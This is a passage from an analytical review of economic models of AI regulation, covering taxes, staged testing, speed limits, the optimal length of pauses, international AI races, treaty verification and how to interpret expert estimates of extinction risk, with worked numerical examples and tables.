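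Private firms move too early because they bear only part of the harm. If a firm's own loss were the square root of d, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume for illustration, every sector would have switched by about year 31 instead of 43. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so a dangerous sector may be among the first to adopt.

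A tax tailored to each sector would fix both problems, but the government would need to know the harm in each one. With 3.8 percent growth, the right tax in year 20 for a sector with d = 3 is about 134 percent of its AI output, which is effectively a ban. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the sectors with the greatest potential harm from using AI until a fixed date and leaving the others free. They prove that some such rule always improves on no regulation if firms bear less than the full harm, and that adding a uniform tax generally improves it further.

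### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns whether AI is dangerous even if nobody uses it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, a draft of an article published in 2025) drops this assumption. Its model has two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit b, and if AI is harmful, each unit also does a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance that regulators discover this in the first period equals the share x of possible uses that they allow. The planner gives the second period a weight of β.

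Suppose the government can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full use in the first period brings b − μd on average and reveals the truth, so the planner keeps AI only if it is safe, which is worth β(1 − μ)b. Full use is therefore better than none if

μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own welfare formula gives a plus. With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, the planner should allow full use if the chance of harm is at most 39 percent. Without learning, the limit is 25 percent. Between the two limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to learn. Partial use is never better than both extremes, because welfare changes along straight lines as the level of use, x, rises.

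If the government can't withdraw AI, more use brings more information but also leaves society with more of a technology that may be harmful. The best first-period use is then

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b)),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and gives positive welfare. The next table compares this with what Gans calls lab learning, in which regulators discover harm with a fixed probability, here one half, however much AI people use.

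| How society learns | Can AI be withdrawn? | Best first-period use if μ = 20% | Best first-period use if μ = 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | either | 100% | 0 |
| From use | yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | no | 69% | 45% |
| In the lab | yes | 100% | 0 |
| In the lab | no | 0 | 0 |

A planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent and cannot reverse adoption should therefore wait if laboratories can find the harm, but start at 69 percent of full use if only experience can reveal it. In the second case, the best level of use falls gradually as the estimated chance of harm, μ, rises, then drops from 41 percent to zero when μ reaches about 28.5 percent. Gans puts this threshold at 33 percent in this example, but the draft's welfare formula is already negative there.

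The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, because these products behave much the same way outside the lab. They work less well for a new social media algorithm, whose effects depend on how millions of people respond to it.

Learning from use also requires society to survive the first accident. If μ is 27 percent and the government can withdraw AI, the planner should allow full use. But if harmful AI might kill everyone without warning, and the loss from extinction is 100 times the benefit of one period's full use, the planner should allow full use only if the chance that harmful AI does this is below about 2 percent. Gans's argument for acceleration is therefore strong for misinformation or job losses and weak for a loss of control.

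### Testing before release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) treat the size of the experiment as a choice. A developer has one AI system and can release it to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

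The planner releases the system at once if its expected harm is smaller than its benefit. Otherwise the planner tests it, and the number of testers depends on how the later gain from knowing whether to release it compares with the immediate harm. Suppose testing a tenth of the population is certain to be informative, and the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers. If the later gain per person is a tenth of the immediate expected loss per tester, the best test covers 2.5 percent of the population. If the gain is half as large, it covers 0.6 percent.

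Some testing is always optimal, because the formula makes the first few testers extremely informative. The choice of formula therefore rules out an immediate ban, as a benefit of √L did in the worked example at the start. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with a fixed cost of testing, some systems would be neither tested nor released. A ban is also possible if release is irreversible, which they represent by giving the second period no weight. Information then has no value, so the planner releases the system either to everyone or to nobody.

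Developers left to themselves also run tests, but on too many people, because they bear little of the harm and are more optimistic than the public. The usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm, and it works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. If they disagree, the result depends on when the developer pays:

- The regulator can charge for harm after it happens. Suppose a system earns 5 per user, the regulator expects harm of 10 and the developer expects 2. The developer expects to pay 2 and releases the system anyway.
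- The regulator can instead charge for the harm that it expects. This stops the release, but an optimistic developer still overestimates the chance that a test will go well and therefore tests too widely. The tax must correct for that, so it depends on the developer's private beliefs. The correction lowers the tax for pessimists, so developers have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose regulating the decisions directly. The regulator first either permits release or requires a test of a set size, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions run similar schemes, known as regulatory sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing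 a limited rollout on its own.

The proposal measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is justified, its rules needlessly keep a useful system off the market. The proposal's advantage over taxes is that the regulator's estimate determines the outcome, but the outcome is then only as good as that estimate.

### Hard limits that move

Developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and regulators may not know what developers are likely to find out. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development gives the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn. Below the limit, extra research adds nothing to the developer's tax, so a developer that discovers a danger has a strong incentive to stop.

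The limit protects against a developer who is just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. This can easily happen with rare disasters, because each year without one makes the developer a little more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the worst case can be arbitrarily bad if the regulator taxes research at a rate that rises with its amount but sets no hard limit. If the regulator also learns, the best limit rises or falls with the regulator's beliefs.

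Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows learning both from use and from waiting, so it covers both the situation Acemoglu and Lensman study and the one Gans studies. It assumes that society can't reverse an increase in the scale of AI. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand AI itself, given only what it knows now, and makes that path the maximum. A developer with worse news can go more slowly, and one with better news has to wait until the regulator has seen enough to raise the limit. This policy has the best worst-case result, and it is the only policy with that result that the regulator would never want to abandon later.

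This rule is extreme in one sense, since it forbids going over the limit at any price, but the limit can be anywhere between a ban and free use. The proof assumes that the developer loses whenever society loses, though perhaps by less. A company that profits from a harmful product, like the social media platform in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, wouldn't slow down voluntarily, so the regulator could rely only on the limit. The worst-case standard also ignores how likely the worst case is. A regulator with good reason to trust a developer's findings might do better on average with a looser rule.

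### When a pause beats both a ban and free use

In the models so far, waiting reveals how dangerous AI is. It can also make AI safer. A simple extension of the one-off gamble gives the best length of pause. Suppose that AI would kill everyone with probability p if society adopted it now, and that safety research during a pause reduces p by a share κ each year. Nothing else changes while society waits. One more year of waiting saves κp of the value of a future with AI. It also delays the net gain from adoption, which is the risk cutoff δ* minus p, at a cost of ρ a year. The planner should therefore keep waiting while κp > ρ(δ* − p), and adopt AI once

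p = δ* · ρ/(ρ + κ).

If the future is worth 100 without AI and 150 with it, δ* is one third. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the best policies are:

| Yearly fall in risk, κ | Adopt when p reaches | Best policy if p starts at 20% | Expected welfare | Best policy if p starts at 50% | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | adopt now | 120 | permanent ban | 100 |
| 2% | 16.7% | pause 9 years | 121 | pause 55 years | 108 |
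| 10% | 5.6% | pause 13 years | 132 | pause 22 years | 127 |

A permanent ban is best only if research can't reduce the risk enough. If the risk falls steadily at any rate, a pause is better than a ban, even when the risk starts at 50 percent. The planner also waits to adopt AI until the risk is well below the cutoff of roughly one in three, because accepting a risk just under the cutoff makes no sense if it would soon be much lower.

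Houlden studies the same question in Jones's model of how long to run AI, with 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. A six-month pause that reduces this chance by 5 or 10 percent lowers welfare in most cases. It raises welfare only if people's utility keeps growing strongly with wealth and either the planner is patient or the reduction is 10 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4 percent. A planner whose utility is close to its ceiling runs AI for only a short time, so making it slightly safer matters little.

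Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, assuming that the hazard falls exponentially during the pause. Two of the original results were pauses of 5 and 13 years, which lower the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.6 and 0.27 percent respectively. In most of the other cases the best length was zero, but these results came from faulty code that Houlden corrected in August 2025, so they are not evidence against pausing. Houlden also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless society invests in safety research during it.

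### When to start a pause

A pause is also dangerous in itself if a powerful model is already running. In Gan's model of a leading AI company, the value of pausing for a month is

(safety knowledge gained in the month) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard while waiting).

At the start of the 18-month period that Gan models, each month of pausing lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). Later, less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent, while the model already running becomes more dangerous. From about month 16, pausing raises the total risk.

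During the pause, the company can also move computing power from capability research to safety research. A 12-month pause of this kind at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Gan proves that if the only aim is to reduce this chance, it is best either not to pause or to pause for as long as the deadline allows. Waiting gets safer as knowledge builds up, so if the first month is worthwhile, the later months are too. In the gamble above, the best pause is of moderate length because the benefits people lose by waiting also count.

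Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence similarly weighs safety progress against the danger of waiting. According to Gan, Bostrom's version with several phases can favour a later pause, since stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by assuming that research productivity triples during the period and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If only one of these changes applies, the best pause starts at once or within about two months.

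Computing power keeps growing during a pause, which Bostrom lists among the ways that pausing could backfire. In Gan's model, this growth reduces risk. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if the company learns nothing, because the company then passes more quickly through the stages at which running its models is most dangerous. This assumes that a fast step to a stronger model is no more dangerous than a slow one. If rushing makes each step riskier, the pause could instead raise the chance of catastrophe.

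### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Gan's main analysis tests whether a government can meet two limits at once. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks. The first limit caps the monthly hazard at 4.9 percent for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The second requires a company to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This limit on delay is a proxy for a rival's ability to catch up.

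Both promises depend on how productive safety research is. Gan expresses this as a fraction of the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. At the end of the period, running the final model without any safety knowledge would bring a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. With all computing power devoted to safety, the company could reduce the hazard by this factor in 17.2 months at the fitted productivity. It has 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. The government therefore can't keep both promises under any rule if productivity is below

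17.2/30 = 0.57

of the fitted value. The real requirement is higher, because the company also has to develop the model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that does both. For the first 12 months the company uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes one eighth of it instead of one half, and the rest goes to safety.

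This policy keeps both promises if research productivity is at least 0.69 times its fitted value. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Full speed would be even more dangerous at the lower productivity, so this comparison understates the benefit. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

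The cost falls quickly if the government can rule out weak safety research:

| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.57 | no, under any rule | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | unknown | – |
| 0.69 | yes | 13% |
| 1 | yes | 4.1% |

In the last row, the company needs to spend only 7.5 months on safety alone, and it can serve customers while it develops the model. The chance of catastrophe is again about 8 percent.

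The ceiling alone offers much less protection. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policy is safe because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end. Limiting the total hazard over the whole period would control the risk more directly.

Rules that fix how the company divides its computing power keep the deadline whatever happens, but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development means more time with dangerous models. A ceiling on the hazard limits the risk but leaves the timing uncertain. If the company enforces it by slowing down whenever the hazard gets too high, it falls 25 months behind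 when productivity is half the fitted value and 52 months behind when it is a quarter.

### When the two limits conflict

Stricter promises narrow the range in which both are possible. Reducing the deadline from 12 months to 6 raises the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.72. Lowering the ceiling to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent per company instead raises it to 0.64. If half of safety knowledge goes out of date as models improve, Gan's policy needs productivity above the fitted value.

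Some of the other assumptions are favourable, namely that the company obeys the rules, that regulators can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the company has an AI that outperforms the top human experts at nearly everything. The 75 percent estimate is far above the medians in surveys of AI researchers and a 25 percent forecast that Gan cites. Lower estimates don't change the productivity limits, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

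If the government can't keep both the ceiling and the 12-month deadline, it has to relax one of them, unless researchers find better safety methods or a less dangerous way to build the final model. If productivity may be only half the fitted value, the government would have to extend the deadline to more than 16 months or raise the ceiling to at least 2.7 percent a month for each company. These figures are minimums because they assume that the company spends all its computing power on safety and still builds the model.

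## What changes when other countries keep building?

A national government that bans AI removes only the danger that comes from its own territory, whereas a world planner's ban would remove all of it. The country's citizens give up the whole benefit of AI and stay exposed to everyone else's systems. Every country may therefore prefer to run AI even when a joint ban would leave each of them better off.

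### Four countries

Suppose that four equal countries each gain 10 percent growth a year from their own AI, and that each country's AI adds 0.5 percent to the yearly chance that everyone dies. A life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, γ is 2, and growth and danger work as in Jones's model of how long to run AI. If one country runs its AI for T years and the other three run theirs for R years in total, its expected welfare is proportional to

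e^(−0.005R) · e^(−0.005T) · u(c₀e^(0.1T)).

The first factor is outside the country's control and multiplies everything else, so it doesn't affect the best T. The country still keeps building while v(c) < g/δ, but δ is now the hazard from its own AI instead of the whole world's.

If the four countries act together, they weigh 10 percent growth against a combined hazard of 2 percent a year. Then g/δ is 5, and since v is already 6, they should stop at once. If each acts alone, it counts only the 0.5 percent hazard it adds itself, so g/δ is 20. With γ = 2, v reaches 20 when consumption has tripled, which takes about 11 years. If all four keep building until then, the chance of extinction is about 20 percent.

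The table gives one country's expected utility, which is 6 if nobody uses AI:

| This country's choice | The other three ban AI | The other three run AI for 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI | 6.00 | 5.09 |
| Run AI for 11 years | 6.31 | 5.35 |

Running AI is better in both columns, yet all four countries end up with 5.35 when they could have had 6. If one country bans AI on its own, it gives up a tripling of its consumption and lowers the chance of extinction only from 20 to 15 percent.

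The loss grows as more countries share the same total hazard:

| Countries | Yearly hazard from each | Years of AI | Chance of extinction | Change in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 9% | −3% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 11 | 20% | −11% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 20 | 33% | −23% |

These results assume that each country grows only through its own AI. If the benefits spread, so that each country's AI adds 2.5 points of growth everywhere, a country acting alone compares 2.5 with 0.5 and stops at once, as the world planner would. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly finds that if every lab published its advances immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In practice, open-source releases come late, leave much out and also help foreign rivals.

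### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

Real-options theory, which puts a value on the right to postpone an irreversible investment, suggests that a country should wait before building risky AI. The more uncertain the outcome and the more harmful a mistake, the more an investor gains by waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reasoning fails when one competitor's mistake ruins all of them.

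Suppose that an advanced AI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first, provided no disaster follows, and nothing to its rival. Deployment costs 10 and carries a 50 percent chance of a disaster that would cause each country a loss of 300. Going first is worth 50 − 150 − 10 = −110, and letting the rival go first is worth −150, so both countries want to go first. The expected loss of 150 is the same in both cases, so either country would deploy as soon as the AI was worth 20, however bad the disaster. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until it was worth 620.

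Distrust makes this worse. If each country thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, deploying first seems to cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. That lowers the expected loss by a tenth of the loss from a disaster, or 30. This is more than the cost of deployment, so each country would deploy even an AI with no economic value.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a deposit that countries lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. In this example it would have to be 600, twice one country's loss, and Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit large enough to match global ruin. The second is a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the prize, 48 percent in this example.

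The size of the disaster cancels out on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys immediately and at the same risk. If waiting postpones deployment, safety research has more time and the size of the disaster matters again.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model that possibility. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety, so a leader that pauses lowers the risk for both. In one of their examples, racing instead of keeping pace with safety raises the growth rate of a firm's profits by 0.5 per period if both firms do it, and by 1 if only that firm does. The outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with these gains:

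- Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because even racing together is more profitable.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer the safe pace, but racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

Greater danger restrains racing firms only once it is large relative to their profits, because they lose only their future profits in a disaster. A hazard too low to slow them can therefore still be far too high for a planner who counts everyone's lives. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

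### Does the number of racers matter?

These models began with *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about each other's progress.

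*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. With few firms, extra resources can make AI safer because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. The article also gives a reason for hope that the four-country example leaves out, which is that a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

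Polborn (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors in an earlier model. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes all of them less reckless. The most reckless competitor determines which levels of risk-taking can last. Whether merging AI projects would reduce risk therefore depends on the model, and a merger from two projects to one is the easiest to defend.

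Gan's model of three competing labs illustrates how much coordination could matter. When the labs race, development takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, as in Gan's other scenarios. Under a common rule on research, development would take 69 months and the chance would be 4 percent. The labs race partly because each counts only a third of the danger it creates, but more because of the prize for arriving first. Without the prize, a lab would accept a month's delay if that lowered the cumulative hazard by just 0.0075. With the prize, the labs don't slow down even though a month's delay would lower the hazard by 0.083. Gan chose the strength of the prize to match the assumed 18 months, so the model doesn't independently explain why the labs move that fast.

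If one lab adopts the cautious rule alone, its rivals slow down only partially. Gan also concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord commits the companies to safety audits but does not limit their speed.

### When a leader can afford to stop

A country that creates nearly all the danger faces nearly the same choice as the world planner. In the four-country example, the total hazard is 2 percent, and a country stops on its own if its AI causes at least 1.67 percentage points of that. If one country caused 1.7 points and another 0.3, the first would ban AI and the second would run it for about 16 years, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

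A large lead also helps in Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), where the leading team may be able to choose the safety level that is best for society and still win. Currie also finds that racers eventually stop once they are rich enough, as each of the four countries does when its consumption has tripled.

For a country to benefit from pausing alone, its lead must be long enough to use for safety research. Gan models a leading country with a rival six months behind that gets about four-fifths of its early progress by copying. If the leader halts, the rival has less and less to copy and needs about a year to catch up. In the model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length.

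The leader would lose its position if it paused alone for more than a year. A joint pause can last longer, and after 24 months the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent, assuming that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other. If both countries have to finish separately, the chance is 79 percent, because the follower still goes through the dangerous stages at full speed after the pause.

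National rules can increase the global danger. In Gan's example, a monthly cap on risk and a rule that companies use older models for research both make the leading country safer but raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere. They slow the leader most in the late stages, when a rival that catches up would have very capable systems. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly across the stages.

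### Trust and verification

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask what it would take for two such racers to stop. Neither knows whether the other is rational or will never stop, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. In their main example the technology is extremely dangerous, with a hazard of 1 per period. If news takes two periods on average, their formulas give three ranges:

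| Belief that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| below about 9% | both race until disaster |
| about 9% to 17% | either both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| above about 17% | rational racers usually stop |

The thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If the technology were less dangerous, stopping would require more trust.

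Faster news about whether the other country has stopped building can prevent cooperation. If the belief is about 8 percent, the two countries can stop together when news takes longer than about 2.3 periods. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation returns only when news takes less than 0.6 periods.

Verification supports a joint ban when it makes cheating worse for a country than keeping the ban. In the four-country example, a country that keeps the ban gets 6. A country that cheats gets 6.31 if nobody notices and 5.35 if the others respond by running their own AI, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 32 percent.

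Gan's model of a pause between two countries uses different payoffs but also requires a 32 percent chance of detecting a breach, and the detection has to come before the cheater catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time available for detection falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, and monitoring has to become more intensive. After 18.9 months in the example, monitoring costs more than the whole gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Even a working agreement of this kind would leave a determined cheater with a 68 percent chance of success, so governments that want security as well as deterrence would have to pay for more monitoring.

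*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start by sharing the locations of major data centres and updates on their AI capabilities, to build the trust needed for verification. As of June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms-control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026).

### Does regulation need a level playing field?

Herzog's call for a global level playing field depends on β, the efficacy of protection. Suppose a country with a β of 0.5 adopts full protection alone, but 60 percent of the risk it removes reappears abroad because developers move or rivals speed up. Its β falls to 0.2, and at the price of stability in the earlier worked example, its best policy is then no protection.

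The same can happen without such leakage. A government that counts only its own citizens' quarter of the harm values a unit of protection at 1.24 instead of 4.97. A unit costs 2, so the government doesn't protect, even though protection would be worthwhile for the world as a whole.

The case for safety spending also weakens when other countries keep building. In the corrected version of Jones's model, a 5 percent risk justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP. If a country's spending affects only the quarter of the risk that comes from its own AI, the first dollar produces safety worth 53 cents, so the optimal amount is zero. Safety research that other countries adopt is an exception, because it also makes foreign AI safer.

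The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments may face a sharper trade-off between capabilities and safety if they think other countries aren't adopting comparable measures. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but controlling one between sovereign states is much harder.

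Countries need strict rules, not just the same rules. If four countries all allow free use, their rules are identical, but the chance of extinction is 20 percent. Each country also needs a way to check that the others are following the rules.

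## What happens when the probabilities are guesses?

The rules so far compare the probability of catastrophe with a threshold. An agreement between countries needs that probability too, since a ceiling on risk is of little use if nobody can measure the risk. But no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so every estimate rests on judgement. Some of the rules work much better than others with such estimates.

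### A probability from productivity data

Herzog tries to avoid expert opinion by deriving the risk from economic data. The simulation starts with US total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain. The series runs from 1950 to 2034, so its last years are projections. A statistical model then gives three possible growth rates of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8 percent a year. Herzog uses the model's link between AI use and economic stability to turn these into a 0.002 to 0.006 percent chance that "normal", non-existential AI risks lead to disaster by 2100.

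Herzog then multiplies this chance by the value of everyone alive. At $9 million for each of 8 billion people, that is $72,000 trillion, so the expected damage is between $1.44 trillion and $4.32 trillion.

Economists can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from growth data. Suppose one economist thinks the chance of a catastrophe this century is 0.005 percent and another thinks it is 10 percent. Both expect the same productivity figures for the years before any catastrophe, so neither has a reason to change their mind after seeing them. In Herzog's formula for survival, δe^(−δL), economists might be able to infer something about AI use, L, from productivity, but someone still has to choose δ.

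Humanity's survival so far isn't much better evidence. Even if today's AI had existed since 1950 and carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of 75 years without one would be 47 percent. Herzog also mentions the "anthropic shadow", the problem that nobody would be alive to record an extinction. *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski 2023) discusses practices that have led to planning with "incredible certitude". Inferring a risk of 0.002 percent from productivity growth is a good example.

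The result also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which the data can't provide. World output is about $105 trillion a year, so a probability of about 0.15 percent would make the expected damage equal to a year of world output. At 10 percent, the damage would be 69 years of output, more than the world could ever pay. The damage is this large partly because the $9 million value of a life is a rich-country figure. If the value of a life were the same multiple of income everywhere as in the United States, the expected damage would equal a year of world output at a risk of about 0.9 percent.

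Herzog concludes that AI applications below the high-risk threshold need little or no regulation, because $4.32 trillion is small compared with world output. But by the paper's test, regulation is worthwhile if it costs less than the damage it prevents, so rules that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $57 billion a year until 2100.

### What experts estimate

The alternative is to ask people who know the field. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is how likely future advances in AI are to wipe out humanity or cause an equally lasting and serious loss of human power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the latest round in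 December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

Other groups ask about different events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on 272 experts and covers 24 areas of risk.

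| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date given | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | the same | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | median 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, rapid progress | the same | median 10% |
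| MIT's experts | catastrophe within five years | at least 10% in 18 of 24 areas |

The last row, which looks the most alarming, uses a much broader definition of catastrophe. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), it includes any event that causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, about a thousandth of yearly world output. It would be a serious mistake for a planner to use that 10 percent as a probability of extinction.

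Forecasts can depend on how a question is worded, even within a single survey. In the December 2024 round, researchers expected machines to be better and cheaper than humans at every task by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

Who answers also matters. About 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics underestimate how robust the method is. A self-selected audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of about 50 percent.

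Forecasts also include guesses about what governments will do. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A government that declined to regulate because of these members' low estimates would remove part of the basis for those estimates.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. The estimates also cover different periods, which makes a large difference to the annual hazard they imply. The expert panel's 10 percent by 2100 implies a steady hazard of about 0.14 percent a year. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, or over 1 percent a year, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI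 could kill us all?* (2026). The AI Futures Project's 75 percent over 18 months, which Gan uses, is nearly 8 percent a month. With 10 percent growth and a life-year worth 6 years of consumption, Jones's planner starts running AI if the hazard is below 1.67 percent a year, so the first two estimates support starting and the third doesn't.

### One gamble: the average is enough

If society adopts AI once and for all, expected welfare is (1 − p)·U(AI), where p is the probability of extinction. Because this is linear in p, the planner needs only the average value of p. A planner who is sure that p is 10 percent should make the same choice as one who thinks 0 and 20 percent are equally likely.

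The right average is the mean, although news reports usually quote the median. With γ = 1.5, 30 percent growth, 3 percent discounting and a life-year worth 6 years of consumption, the risk cutoff was 15.8 percent. The researchers' median estimate was below this cutoff in both 2023 and 2024 and their mean was above it, so a government would adopt AI if it used the median but not if it used the mean.

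The mean depends heavily on the highest answers. If one researcher in ten answered 90 percent, those answers would account for 9 of the mean's 18.3 percentage points. Giving every respondent equal weight is also a judgement, and a government might have good reasons to trust some more than others.

The spread does matter if the planner can learn the truth before deciding. Suppose the future is worth 100 without AI and 150 with it, and p is equally likely to be 0 or 50 percent. Adopting AI without learning more gives expected welfare of 112.5. If tests reveal p first, the planner adopts AI only if p is 0, and expected welfare rises to 125.

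### A long run: the spread matters

The spread also matters in Jones's model of how long to run AI, even if the planner learns nothing in advance. With 10 percent growth and v at 6, as before, a planner with log utility should stop at once if the hazard is known to be 2 percent a year.

Now suppose that AI is either completely safe or has a hazard of 4 percent a year, with equal probability. The average hazard is still 2 percent, but the chance of surviving T years is now (1 + e^(−0.04T))/2 instead of e^(−0.02T). Leaving out the constant N/ρ, expected welfare is:

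| Years of AI | Log utility, hazard known to be 2% | Log utility, 0% or 4% | γ = 2, 0% or 4% | Chance of extinction, 0% or 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 28% |
| 40 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 40% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 43% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 49% |

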